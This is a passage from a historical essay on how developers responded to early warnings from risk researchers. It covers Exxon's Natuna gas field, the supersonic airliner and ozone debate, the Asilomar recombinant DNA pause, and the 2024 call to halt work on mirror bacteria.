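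The campaign's effect on policy is harder to establish. Brulle says the coalition played an important role in obstructing action. But in July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States without binding developing countries. Many senators had reasons of their own, such as the fear of losing jobs to China, though lobbyists encouraged those fears.

### What was still open in 1954

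The contact came late for American cars, judged by Arthur's model. Petrol had dominated the market for fifty years and already had a network of refineries, pipelines and filling stations. A lack of electricity had held back electric cars in 1900. Almost every American home had power by 1954, but nobody was selling a good electric car.

The 1954 contact between oil companies and climate scientists came early in the world's use of fossil fuels. More than four-fifths of all fossil fuel burning has happened since then. There were fewer than 100 million motor vehicles in 1954, compared with well over a billion today, and Congress did not fund the interstate highways until 1956. Nearly all of the coal-fired power stations now in use, including China's, were built decades later, and the first full-scale American nuclear station did not open until 1957.

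Many of these choices were more limited than they appear from the dates, because a country where people were just starting to buy cars in 1970 could get cheap, proven petrol cars but hardly any electric ones. Countries had more choice in how they generated electricity. France built most of its nuclear plants after the oil shock of 1973, which reduced the carbon dioxide emissions from its electricity even though that was not the aim.

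Epstein's remark could not have justified any of this in 1954. He had written only that the effects might be significant, and Keeling had not yet shown that carbon dioxide was rising. The reasonable response would have been to fund more measurements, which were cheap. Keeling's programme on Mauna Loa cost about $100,000 a year in the early 1960s, when cuts to the federal budget nearly ended it. Oil companies had given the Air Pollution Foundation twice that amount in 1955 alone.

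By 1982 the science was strong enough to influence investments. Exxon was planning to make synthetic oil from coal and shale, which would release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. It abandoned its huge shale project in Colorado that year, but it did so because costs had risen and oil prices had fallen.

### The Natuna gas field

Climate research did affect one of Exxon's investments. In 1980 the company signed a contract to develop Natuna, one of the world's largest gas fields, off Indonesia. The field held 46 trillion cubic feet of usable gas, mixed with 154 trillion cubic feet of other gases, mostly carbon dioxide. Exxon would have to separate the carbon dioxide before it could ship the usable gas, and the cheapest way to get rid of it was to release it into the air.

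The manager of Exxon's Natuna project calculated that producing and burning the field's gas would emit almost twice as much carbon dioxide as burning coal for the same energy. Exxon consulted Hansen and other climate scientists, and tested whether it could bubble the carbon dioxide into the sea. Its modellers found that the carbon dioxide would escape within about ten years. Pumping it back underground would work but looked too expensive.

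Although Indonesia's government did not object to releasing the gas, Exxon's directors did, according to former employees interviewed for Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Business Ambition Collided with Climate Change Under a Distant Sea*. Some directors accepted the science and others feared a public relations disaster, but they repeatedly told staff that the project could not go ahead until someone had dealt with the carbon dioxide at a reasonable cost.

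Exxon held back without ever firmly deciding to leave the gas in the ground. In 1994 Exxon and Indonesia agreed to spend up to $40 billion on the field, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Exxon Corp., Indonesia to Develop Natural Gas Field in S. China Sea*. ExxonMobil withdrew in 2017 after what it called a "technology and market review", PYMNTS reported in *Indonesia* (2017). According to The Independent, the company suggested that any of a "huge range of reasons" might explain why it had not developed the field. Gas that is 70 per cent carbon dioxide is expensive to process, whether or not a company cares about the climate.

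Still, for several years Exxon held back from the cheapest option, although no law required it to. The directors had a business reason to listen to their scientists, because Natuna would have been the world's largest single source of carbon dioxide. Exxon would have taken the blame for it, and future regulation could have ruined an investment that had to pay off over decades.

Oil companies had no financial reason to sell less oil. The carbon dioxide came from millions of exhaust pipes and chimneys, no government charged for it, and if Exxon had cut production, its rivals could have sold more. The climatologist Michael Mann told Inside Climate News that it would have taken only one prominent oil executive to speak up. That is probably too hopeful, since President Johnson had told Congress about rising carbon dioxide in 1965 and emissions kept growing. But an executive who believed the company's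 scientists could have asked for a tax or limit on every oil company, which would have removed the fear of losing sales to rivals. Exxon instead spent the 1990s fighting such limits.

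## Supersonic airliners and the ozone layer, from 1970

Before anyone had built an American supersonic transport, an airliner meant to fly faster than sound, scientists discussed the damage it might do to the atmosphere. Oil companies, by contrast, had been in business for almost a century when scientists first mentioned the climate to them.

President Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic airliner in June 1963, largely because Britain and France were developing their own, Concorde. By 1971 the plan was for two prototypes and then a fleet of about 500 planes. They would cruise at about 20 kilometres, nearly twice as high as ordinary jets, in the stratosphere, which contains most of the world's ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer.

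### Why Congress stopped the project

Kennedy warned Congress that the technology might not work, the plane might lose money, and the public might not tolerate its noise. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Supersonic Transport*, argue that all three warnings had come true by 1969. Boeing had won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but it gave up the swinging wings because the machinery was too heavy. Its next design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's figure.

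A plane that flies faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom can be heard along the whole supersonic part of the route, in a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the airliner project, subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and about a quarter of the residents polled didn't think they could learn to live with the noise. Boeing's new design would have made booms about 50 per cent stronger than the ones in Oklahoma City.

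In 1969 President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the supersonic airliner project. Both were unfavourable, and the second, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended that the government withdraw from it. Nixon went ahead anyway and kept Garwin's report secret. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had advised against the plane that March. A year later DuBridge told a congressman "I am a soldier" to explain why he was now defending it.

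Outsiders had more success. William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in the evenings and on weekends. Newspapers printed his maps of the "bang zones" that the planes would create. Garwin testified publicly at Congress's invitation that one plane would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Fifteen economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, opposed the project on economic grounds.

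In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against further funding for the supersonic airliner. Negotiators from the two chambers restored the money, and the Senate rejected their compromise, but a stopgap law kept the project going until 31 March 1971, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). On 18 March the House voted 218 to 204 to stop funding the project, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*. The Senate did the same six days later.

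Ozone came up late in the debate, and the argument was about water vapour from the engines. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's environmental council, told a congressional committee that 500 planes might add enough water to the stratosphere to destroy some of its ozone. That December Halstead Harrison, of Boeing's own research laboratory, published a calculation that put the loss at 3.8 per cent. On the eve of the House vote Senator William Proxmire, the project's leading opponent, said the planes would cause skin cancer.

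Congress had heard a warning about the wrong exhaust gas, since water vapour turned out to be nearly harmless to ozone. In a review for NASA, *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991), the Berkeley chemist Harold Johnston reported that a 1989 model estimated the ozone loss from the fleet's water at less than a tenth of one per cent.

Historians and participants disagree about what decided the vote. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers the sonic boom the key to the opponents' victory, while Primack and von Hippel think Congress acted mainly because it had better uses for the money. The two causes are hard to separate because the FAA had based many of its sales forecasts on supersonic flights over land, so public anger about booms also weakened the business case. The opposition grew out of concern about noise, but cost probably persuaded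 most of the members who changed their votes.

Ozone was probably the third most important issue, far behind the first two. Eight members switching sides would have reversed the House vote, so Proxmire's charge may have mattered there. But the Senate had already voted against the plane in December, when ozone was a minor part of the case against it.

### Nitrogen oxides and a rejected motion

On the day of the House vote, a government advisory panel on the plane's environmental effects opened a two-day meeting in Boulder, Colorado. Atmospheric scientists explained how air moves in the stratosphere, and aircraft experts told them the fleet's planned size, fuel use and engine emissions. General Electric's engineers expected the engines to emit 42 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel.

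Most of those at the Boulder meeting were thinking about water. A summer study sponsored by MIT had concluded in 1970 that nitrogen oxides could be neglected. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had proposed the same year that these gases control the natural amount of ozone, but nobody there mentioned his paper. Park and London had added a short calculation on nitrogen oxides to their paper on water, and found an ozone loss of only 1.8 per cent.

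Johnston, who had measured reactions between ozone and nitrogen oxides since the 1940s, was also there. He moved that the panel treat the oxides as potentially important, but the panel voted the motion down. He then noticed that Park and London had used a reaction rate 10,000 times too large, as he recalled in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* (Johnston, 1981). When he corrected the rate and used a new measurement for one of the water reactions, the calculated loss was 49 per cent.

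The chemistry begins with the way ozone forms. Ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule (O₂) into two atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone (O₃). Jet engines make nitric oxide (NO) because the air in them gets hot enough for its nitrogen and oxygen to combine. In the stratosphere, nitric oxide destroys ozone in two steps:

1. NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂. Nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes nitrogen dioxide.
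2. NO₂ + O → NO + O₂. Nitrogen dioxide meets a free oxygen atom and turns back into nitric oxide.

The nitric oxide can then react with another ozone molecule. Each cycle removes one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom that could have formed another, so a small amount of nitric oxide can destroy a lot of ozone.

The effect of aircraft exhaust on ozone depends heavily on altitude. Below about 13 kilometres, nitrogen oxides react with methane to produce ozone, much as they do in city smog. Air at 20 kilometres mixes slowly with the air below it, so exhaust released there can stay for years.

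Johnston published his estimate in *Science* in August 1971, five months after the votes. Nobody could then calculate how the exhaust would spread, so he worked out the result for a range of possibilities. He made these assumptions:

- The fleet would have 500 planes, flying at 20 kilometres and burning 77 billion kilograms of fuel a year.
- Each kilogram of fuel would produce 15 grams of nitric oxide, about a third of General Electric's figure.
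- The gas would stay in the stratosphere for two years and spread evenly around the globe.
- It would occupy a layer between 1 and 16 kilometres deep.

The calculated loss of ozone ranged from 3 to 23 per cent, depending on the depth of the layer. Near busy routes, where exhaust might be ten times as concentrated, the loss could reach 50 per cent.

These calculations were crude, but a simpler comparison supports his concern. Scientists later established how much nitrogen oxide forms naturally in the stratosphere, and the fleet Johnston considered would have added about the same amount. Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972) reported that by October of that year a National Academy of Sciences panel had found his conclusions credible.

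The risk could therefore have been recognized in March 1971, at least as something to investigate. The meeting brought together a chemist who understood the reactions and engineers who knew what the plane would emit, but most of the experts there rejected the correct idea.

### The Climatic Impact Assessment Program

In the autumn of 1971 Congress told the Department of Transportation to find out what supersonic planes would do to the stratosphere. The resulting Climatic Impact Assessment Program ran from January 1972 to 1975 and cost about $20 million. It involved more than 50 projects and about 1,000 scientists, according to *Pollution of the stratosphere*, a review of its results. Johnston believed his article had led directly to the programme.

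The programme's scientists measured nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, many of them for the first time, and found roughly the amounts that Crutzen had predicted. One of the programme's models, using Johnston's emissions figures, gave an average ozone loss of 12 per cent worldwide and 25 per cent near the North Pole. The programme recommended that engineers redesign aircraft engines to emit one-sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide.

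The department issued the findings in January 1975, and its executive summary caused a dispute. The summary described an improved plane, not yet developed, that would not harm the ozone layer. According to Shortform's *Causes and Effects of Ozone Depletion*, which summarises Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt*, it left out the main estimate for the plane Boeing had designed, which was that a fleet of 500 would deplete the ozone layer by 10 to 20 per cent. Newspapers reported that the supersonic plane had been cleared, and some attacked the scientists who had raised the alarm.

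LitCharts' *Harold Johnston Character Analysis* notes that a letter in *Science* corrected the record but reached far fewer people. In the department's defense, its scientists had recommended cleaner engines. But no such engines existed, and the summary did not explain how badly they were needed.

The quarrel had little effect on aircraft, because Congress had stopped the American plane four years earlier. Concorde entered service in 1976, but airlines flew only about a dozen, too few to measurably affect the world's ozone.

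### From aircraft exhaust to spray cans

In 1973 scientists realised that chlorine could destroy ozone in a cycle much like the one for nitric oxide. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. At the time nobody knew of a large source of chlorine in the stratosphere.

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Johnston and colleagues credit the aircraft programme with some of the concepts Molina and Rowland used. Nitrous oxide was already a precedent, because it too rises from the ground unchanged and breaks down in the stratosphere, where it is the natural source of nitrogen oxides.

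When the aircraft programme ended, Congress gave stratospheric research to NASA, which concentrated on chlorine. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and they later phased it out. Crutzen, Molina and Rowland shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The most valuable result of the research on supersonic airliners was a warning about CFCs, an unrelated technology. Chemists might have discovered the danger from CFCs without the airliner, since James Lovelock had already detected one of the gases in the air over the Atlantic, but they would probably have taken longer to establish how serious it was. In 1971 hardly anyone studied the chemistry of the stratosphere, and by 1975 about a thousand scientists had worked on it, with new instruments and a common set of reaction rates.

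### How the estimates moved

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California repeated its calculation for supersonic aircraft every time chemists revised the reaction rates. It kept the emissions the same, so the changes in its results are easy to follow.

| Date of calculation | Effect on total ozone of nitrogen oxides released at 20 km |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss |
| 1975 | 10% loss |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | A gain |
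| 1981 | 5% loss |
| 1982 to 1988 | About 10% loss |

The gain in ozone appeared after new measurements of reactions involving fragments of water molecules. In the revised model, the altitude at which nitrogen oxides stop making ozone and start destroying it rose above 20 kilometres. Researchers would have reassured a developer who asked for advice in those years. In a NASA assessment, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues concluded that fleets of a realistic size "should not cause concern", and that 100 planes would slightly increase ozone.

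The models of 1979 predicted far more nitric acid in the stratosphere than balloons and aircraft had found, a sign that something in the models was wrong. In 1980 chemists discovered that hydroxyl, a fragment of the water molecule, reacted with several other substances much faster than they had thought. With the new rates, the models again showed a loss of ozone.

Researchers also looked for past events that could test the theory. In August 1972 a burst of protons from the Sun had created nitrogen oxides high above the Arctic, and a satellite recorded a drop in ozone that matched the theory fairly well. Nuclear bomb tests in 1961 and 1962 had put nitrogen oxides lower down, closer to where airliners would fly. According to one model, these oxides had removed 4 per cent of the world's ozone by 1963, but ozone varies so much naturally that nobody could tell whether this had happened.

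Johnston wrote in 1981 that scientists could not prove a large fleet of supersonic airliners safe or unsafe, and had not been able to in 1970 either. He thought they had always had good reason to call for an assessment, and he expected a clear answer within ten years.

In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They traced it to reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which the models had left out. These reactions lock up nitrogen oxides as nitric acid and release chlorine in a form that attacks ozone. When modellers included reactions on particles, the calculated ozone loss from supersonic aircraft fell almost to zero, as Johnston acknowledged in *Harold Johnston Festschrift* (2001). The danger from CFCs was greater than the older models had predicted.

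### NASA tries again, with chemists in the room

By the late 1980s American manufacturers were interested in supersonic airliners again. The plane they had in mind would carry about 300 people, three times as many as Concorde, and fly far enough to cross the Pacific. From 1988 to 1990 NASA held informal meetings with Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the two large American engine makers, along with a few atmospheric scientists, including Johnston. The manufacturers said they wouldn't build the plane unless somebody solved the problems of cost, materials, noise and ozone.

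Since 1971, manufacturers had made engines more efficient, and nitrogen oxide emissions had risen from 20–35 grams per kilogram of fuel to 35–55. Calculations at the time, which did not yet include reactions on particles, implied that a fleet with these engines would destroy about 15 per cent of the world's ozone.

NASA's High-Speed Research programme began in 1990 and studied the engines and the atmosphere side by side. Its emissions target was 5 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel. NASA set a target because of concern about ozone, but the number came from engineers. In 1988 one engineer had given 5 grams, plus or minus 2, as the lowest level theoretically possible, and expected to reach it by 1997. NASA announced the goal in 1989, before its atmospheric assessment had started. Japan's supersonic programme aimed for a similar level, according to the IPCC's *Aviation and the Global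 Atmosphere*.

The two professions first had to agree on how to weigh nitrogen oxide emissions. Some engineers added the weights of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, while others calculated the weight as if all the emissions were nitrogen dioxide, which is about 50% heavier than nitric oxide. In 1990 the programme chose the second method.

To reach the target, Pratt & Whitney and General Electric proposed to vaporise the fuel and mix it thoroughly with plenty of air before burning it. This avoids the hot spots where most nitrogen oxides form, but the mixture could ignite too soon or the flame could travel back up the duct. Experimental combustors got down to about 5 grams in laboratory tests, but no engine with one had flown when the programme ended.

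Meanwhile, seven groups of modellers included reactions on particles when they calculated how different planes would affect the world's ozone. Mach 1 is the speed of sound, and faster planes fly higher.

| Cruising speed | 5 g per kg of fuel | 15 g per kg | 45 g per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 1.6 | 0.1% gain | 0.2% gain | Not given |
| Mach 2.4 | 0.1% loss | 0.4% loss | 2.4% loss |
| Mach 3.2 | 0.7% loss | 2.3% loss | Not given |

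The programme chose a plane that would fly at Mach 2.4. In its final assessment, in 1998, NASA estimated that 500 of them would reduce ozone in the northern hemisphere by 0.4 per cent if the engines met the target. The plausible range ran from a loss of 2.5 per cent to a gain of 0.5 per cent. Johnston, who had raised the alarm in 1971, accepted the finding, although his clear answer had taken 17 years instead of ten.

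Boeing withdrew in 1998 because it no longer expected to build a plane that was both quiet enough for airports and profitable. NASA closed the programme the next year because it needed money for the International Space Station. By then the estimated ozone loss was too small to have been the main reason.

This attempt to design a supersonic airliner gave risk researchers a better opportunity than any other. They worked with the developers before anyone had chosen an engine, and the developers treated protecting the ozone layer as a condition for going ahead. This contact produced a safeguard, a cleaner combustor, but didn't change the kind of plane being designed. Because no plane was built with the combustor, nobody can say whether the manufacturers would have kept to the emissions target once it reduced the plane's range or increased its fuel use.

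### Supersonic projects since 2025

In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test plane faster than sound. The company plans an airliner called Overture, which would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 and an altitude of about 18 kilometres. The slowest plane in NASA's comparison would fly at a similar speed, and the modellers expected that plane to increase ozone slightly.

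That comparison is weak evidence about a new plane. In 1990 Johnston thought no model was good enough to show where between 14 and 19 kilometres it was safe to emit large amounts of nitrogen oxides. In one model, a modest change to how air mixes had altered the ozone loss from planes at 15 to 18 kilometres by a factor of 70. Models have improved since, and researchers have simulated new fleets, but the result still depends on how high the planes fly, what engines they use and how many there are. The National Research Council's *A Review of NASA's 'Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft' Project* (1999) warned that scientists would have to repeat the assessment for any other type of aircraft.

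The 5-gram target does not bind Boom or anyone else, because it was a research programme's goal and never became law. International standards limit the nitrogen oxides that engines emit around airports, but not at cruising altitude.

The campaign against noise had a longer-lasting legal effect. In the early 1970s the FAA banned civil aircraft from making sonic booms over the United States. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it and set noise limits for supersonic planes instead.

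## Biologists who held back: recombinant DNA in 1975 and mirror life since 2024

The makers of supersonic airliners learned about ozone from chemists outside their industry. Molecular biologists have twice called for a halt to experiments in their own field, but both times someone else raised the concern with them first.

### A telephone call, a letter and a conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses in 1972. The next year Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco, put joined DNA into bacteria, which copied it whenever they divided. A bacterium could now carry a gene from a frog or a human.

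Berg had also planned to put DNA from one of his viruses, which came from monkeys and caused tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues, who couldn't assure him that the experiment was safe, so he postponed it.

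Other biologists raised the subject at a conference in 1973 and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to "voluntarily defer" experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or put DNA from animal viruses into them. The signers included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Nobody had been harmed, and Berg admitted that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile work. Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone can tell, scientists everywhere kept to it.

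The pause was meant to last until an international meeting, held at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the technique had no practical application yet, though the organisers were sure that it would have one. The participants agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. They also wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and said that a few kinds of experiment should still not be done, including some with DNA from dangerous microbes.

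The scientists at Asilomar did not agree easily. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates on both sides. He says the participants didn't start drawing up guidelines until the lawyers present mentioned liability. Fear of lawsuits may have helped the scientists agree, though they had come out of concern for the public.

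### Rules that loosened as the evidence came in

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into rules for its grant holders. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite with airlocks, and three levels for how weakened the host bacteria had to be. Requirements were stricter for DNA from species more closely related to humans, because a virus in monkey DNA seemed more likely to infect people than one in frog DNA.

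Scientists then tested some of their fears and found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In another experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the decade, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions. The framework remained in place, and the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the 1975 guidelines as the model for the NIH's current ones.

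Watson had turned against the restrictions by the time of the conference. *The Doomsday Organism* (Zadeh, 2026) quotes him warning colleagues that they were delaying research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Later evidence supported his view, but he could not have known that in 1975, and the precautions were a small burden, since the general pause lasted about seven months.

The rules affected which scientists could do which experiments. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England, because the rules required the highest level of containment. A rival team at Genentech, a new company, built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. The rules were much more lenient about synthetic genes, and Genentech made human insulin first. But both teams were trying to make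 the same product, which went on sale in 1982.

Recombinant DNA therefore fits the weak form of the claim for early contact. Scientists changed their laboratory practice and delayed some experiments, but nearly all of those experiments eventually went ahead. The field's direction hardly changed, and most of the people at Asilomar had never wanted to change it.

### What Asilomar left out

Sundaram counts about 150 molecular biologists at the conference, a few lawyers and one bioethicist. She asks whether the scientists were trying to head off stricter regulation by outsiders. If so, they succeeded, since Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none. But the scientists doing the experiments also knew the most about them, and the rules they agreed on were strict enough to annoy many of the scientists themselves.

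In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents, none of them a biologist in the field, reviewed it. The panel decided the work could continue with some extra precautions. This suggests that inviting a wider range of people to Asilomar would have made the decision there more legitimate without changing it much.

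The organisers also kept biological weapons and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, objected that they had treated recombinant DNA as a problem that needed "a technical fix" and excluded questions about the purpose of the research. Berg later replied that they had left these subjects out deliberately, because time was short and the safety of the experiments was more urgent than uses that were still speculative.

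His reply is stronger for gene therapy than for weapons. Doctors did not try gene therapy with recombinant DNA in an approved trial until 1990, but the Soviet Union, which sent delegates to Asilomar, was then setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics for germ warfare. A discussion in California is unlikely to have stopped that programme, but the conference's rules protected people only from accidents by scientists who wanted to be careful.

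### Mirror life and its dangers

Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and its DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. None exists, and evolution can't produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse everything at once.

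Scientists already make individual mirror molecules, which are useful as medicines because the body is slow to break them down. The same property would be dangerous in an organism that could reproduce. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might not detect a mirror bacterium until it had multiplied enough to kill. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

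In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They didn't think safeguards would solve the problem, because laboratories have accidents, somebody could remove the safeguards from a deliberately weakened strain, and no one could treat the whole biosphere with drugs. Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies whose faults they could correct easily, but nobody could reverse the spread of a mirror bacterium.

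### How the developers changed their minds

As early as 1992, when chemists announced the first mirror-image protein, others at Purdue University pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Ornes reports that biologists gave this danger little thought because such an organism seemed impossibly remote.

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder. They settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. The foundation gave five researchers $4 million over four years. *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, the university's announcement by Dillon, describes their ultimate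 aim as being able to start up a mirror cell. The project included a museum exhibition and a bioethics panel led by a sociologist.

The warning came from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been studying catastrophic biological risks, began funding research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT in 2019. Esvelt had already argued for restraint with one of his own inventions, a method of spreading genetic changes through wild populations. The more he read about mirror life, the more it worried him. Over dinner in February 2022, he explained his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman, hoping the same, took the question to immunologists and ecologists.

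By late 2023 Relman was working with the chemist Jack Szostak and a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the five grant holders. They asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he looked at the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect an invader, and found that these depend on handedness. Glass heard the arguments in early 2024 from Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy, and said he started "feeling ill" as they went through them.

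Mirror life is better described as early contact that worked than as the usual story of scientists who blew the whistle on themselves. Risk researchers brought developers an argument that the developers had missed, and spent months letting them try to refute it. Adamala told Ornes she was embarrassed that she hadn't been the one to raise the risks.

### What the signers gave up

The paper appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 signers included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even weakened ones, unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. The signers thought the capability was at least a decade away. They wanted no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules.

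Four of the five researchers on the 2019 grant (Adamala, Neal Devaraj, Farren Isaacs and Irene Chen) signed it, as did Glass. Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had started working towards a mirror cell in about 2018 and had looked forward to seeing the field succeed in the coming decades.

They gave up that goal but kept their livelihoods. Common Dreams reports that Adamala changed course in 2023, about when the grant was due to end. The signers could still make mirror molecules and build ordinary synthetic cells. They had also argued that mirror bacteria offered few benefits that scientists couldn't get in other ways.

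Even so, this is the clearest example so far of the strong form of the claim. The university's announcement records what the researchers intended in 2019, and their article records the opposite intention five years later. They say they changed their minds because they learned about the danger. No lawsuit, price or rival product explains the change. It is less certain that anyone would otherwise have made mirror bacteria, since the field was small and might have failed or run out of money.

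### Meetings, funders and rules

Biologists discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, at a meeting for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. Zadeh reports that by April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent mirror life. Nearly a hundred people met in Paris in June and, according to The Debrief, agreed that self-regulation would not be enough. Further meetings followed in Manchester, Washington and Singapore.

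Funders and official bodies also responded. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of science, announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. In *Mirror Life* (March 2026), the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on limits.

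The firmest rule on mirror life so far is a U.S. funding ban. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, which a footnote says includes creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal research money for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal money must also report privately funded research of this kind every year.

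The policy doesn't make it illegal to create a mirror organism with private money. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. No binding international ban exists either.

Meanwhile, related research has advanced. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that in 2026 researchers at Adamala's university assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell is neither mirror life nor fully alive, but progress of this kind brings a mirror organism closer, whether or not the researchers intend it.

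### The dissenters

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" because it could not digest much of the food that other bacteria eat. The signers accept that it would grow slowly, but they expect few things to kill it, and a population increases whenever its members divide faster than they die.

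Neither side can settle the matter by experiment without making the organism. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a British expert meeting, points out that reversed molecules might also make a bacterium worse at causing disease, and nobody knows how the two effects would balance. Two of the *Science* signers took part in that meeting. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that participants at an American workshop in September 2025 said much of the evidence needed to judge the threat was missing.

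Scientists disagree more sharply about where research should stop. Adamala would stop it before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent a decade trying to build one because it could produce medicines, and he thinks a mirror ribosome is still far from a living organism. Adamala's limit would rule out this work, and Zhu did not sign the paper.

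Some critics distrust the warning's sponsors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Esvelt's research and helps fund the organisation that requested the American workshop. The foundation looks for catastrophic risks, so it may be too ready to find one, the opposite of General Motors' bias towards hearing that its fuel was safe. But sceptics were able to make their case at the workshop the foundation helped bring about, and the developers who changed their minds had strong reason to look for mistakes in the argument.

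### Why these developers listened

Both groups of biologists were in a very different position from the companies that sold leaded petrol.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Leaded petrol, 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A few university laboratories | A few university and non-profit laboratories | Three large companies |
| Money at stake | Research grants | Research grants | About $36 million a year, by GM's estimate |
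| Sales so far | None | None | About 300 million gallons |
| Who might be harmed | Laboratory workers, then perhaps the public | Everyone | Factory workers, then the public |
| What developers gave up | Some experiments, for months or years | The goal itself | Sales, for about a year |

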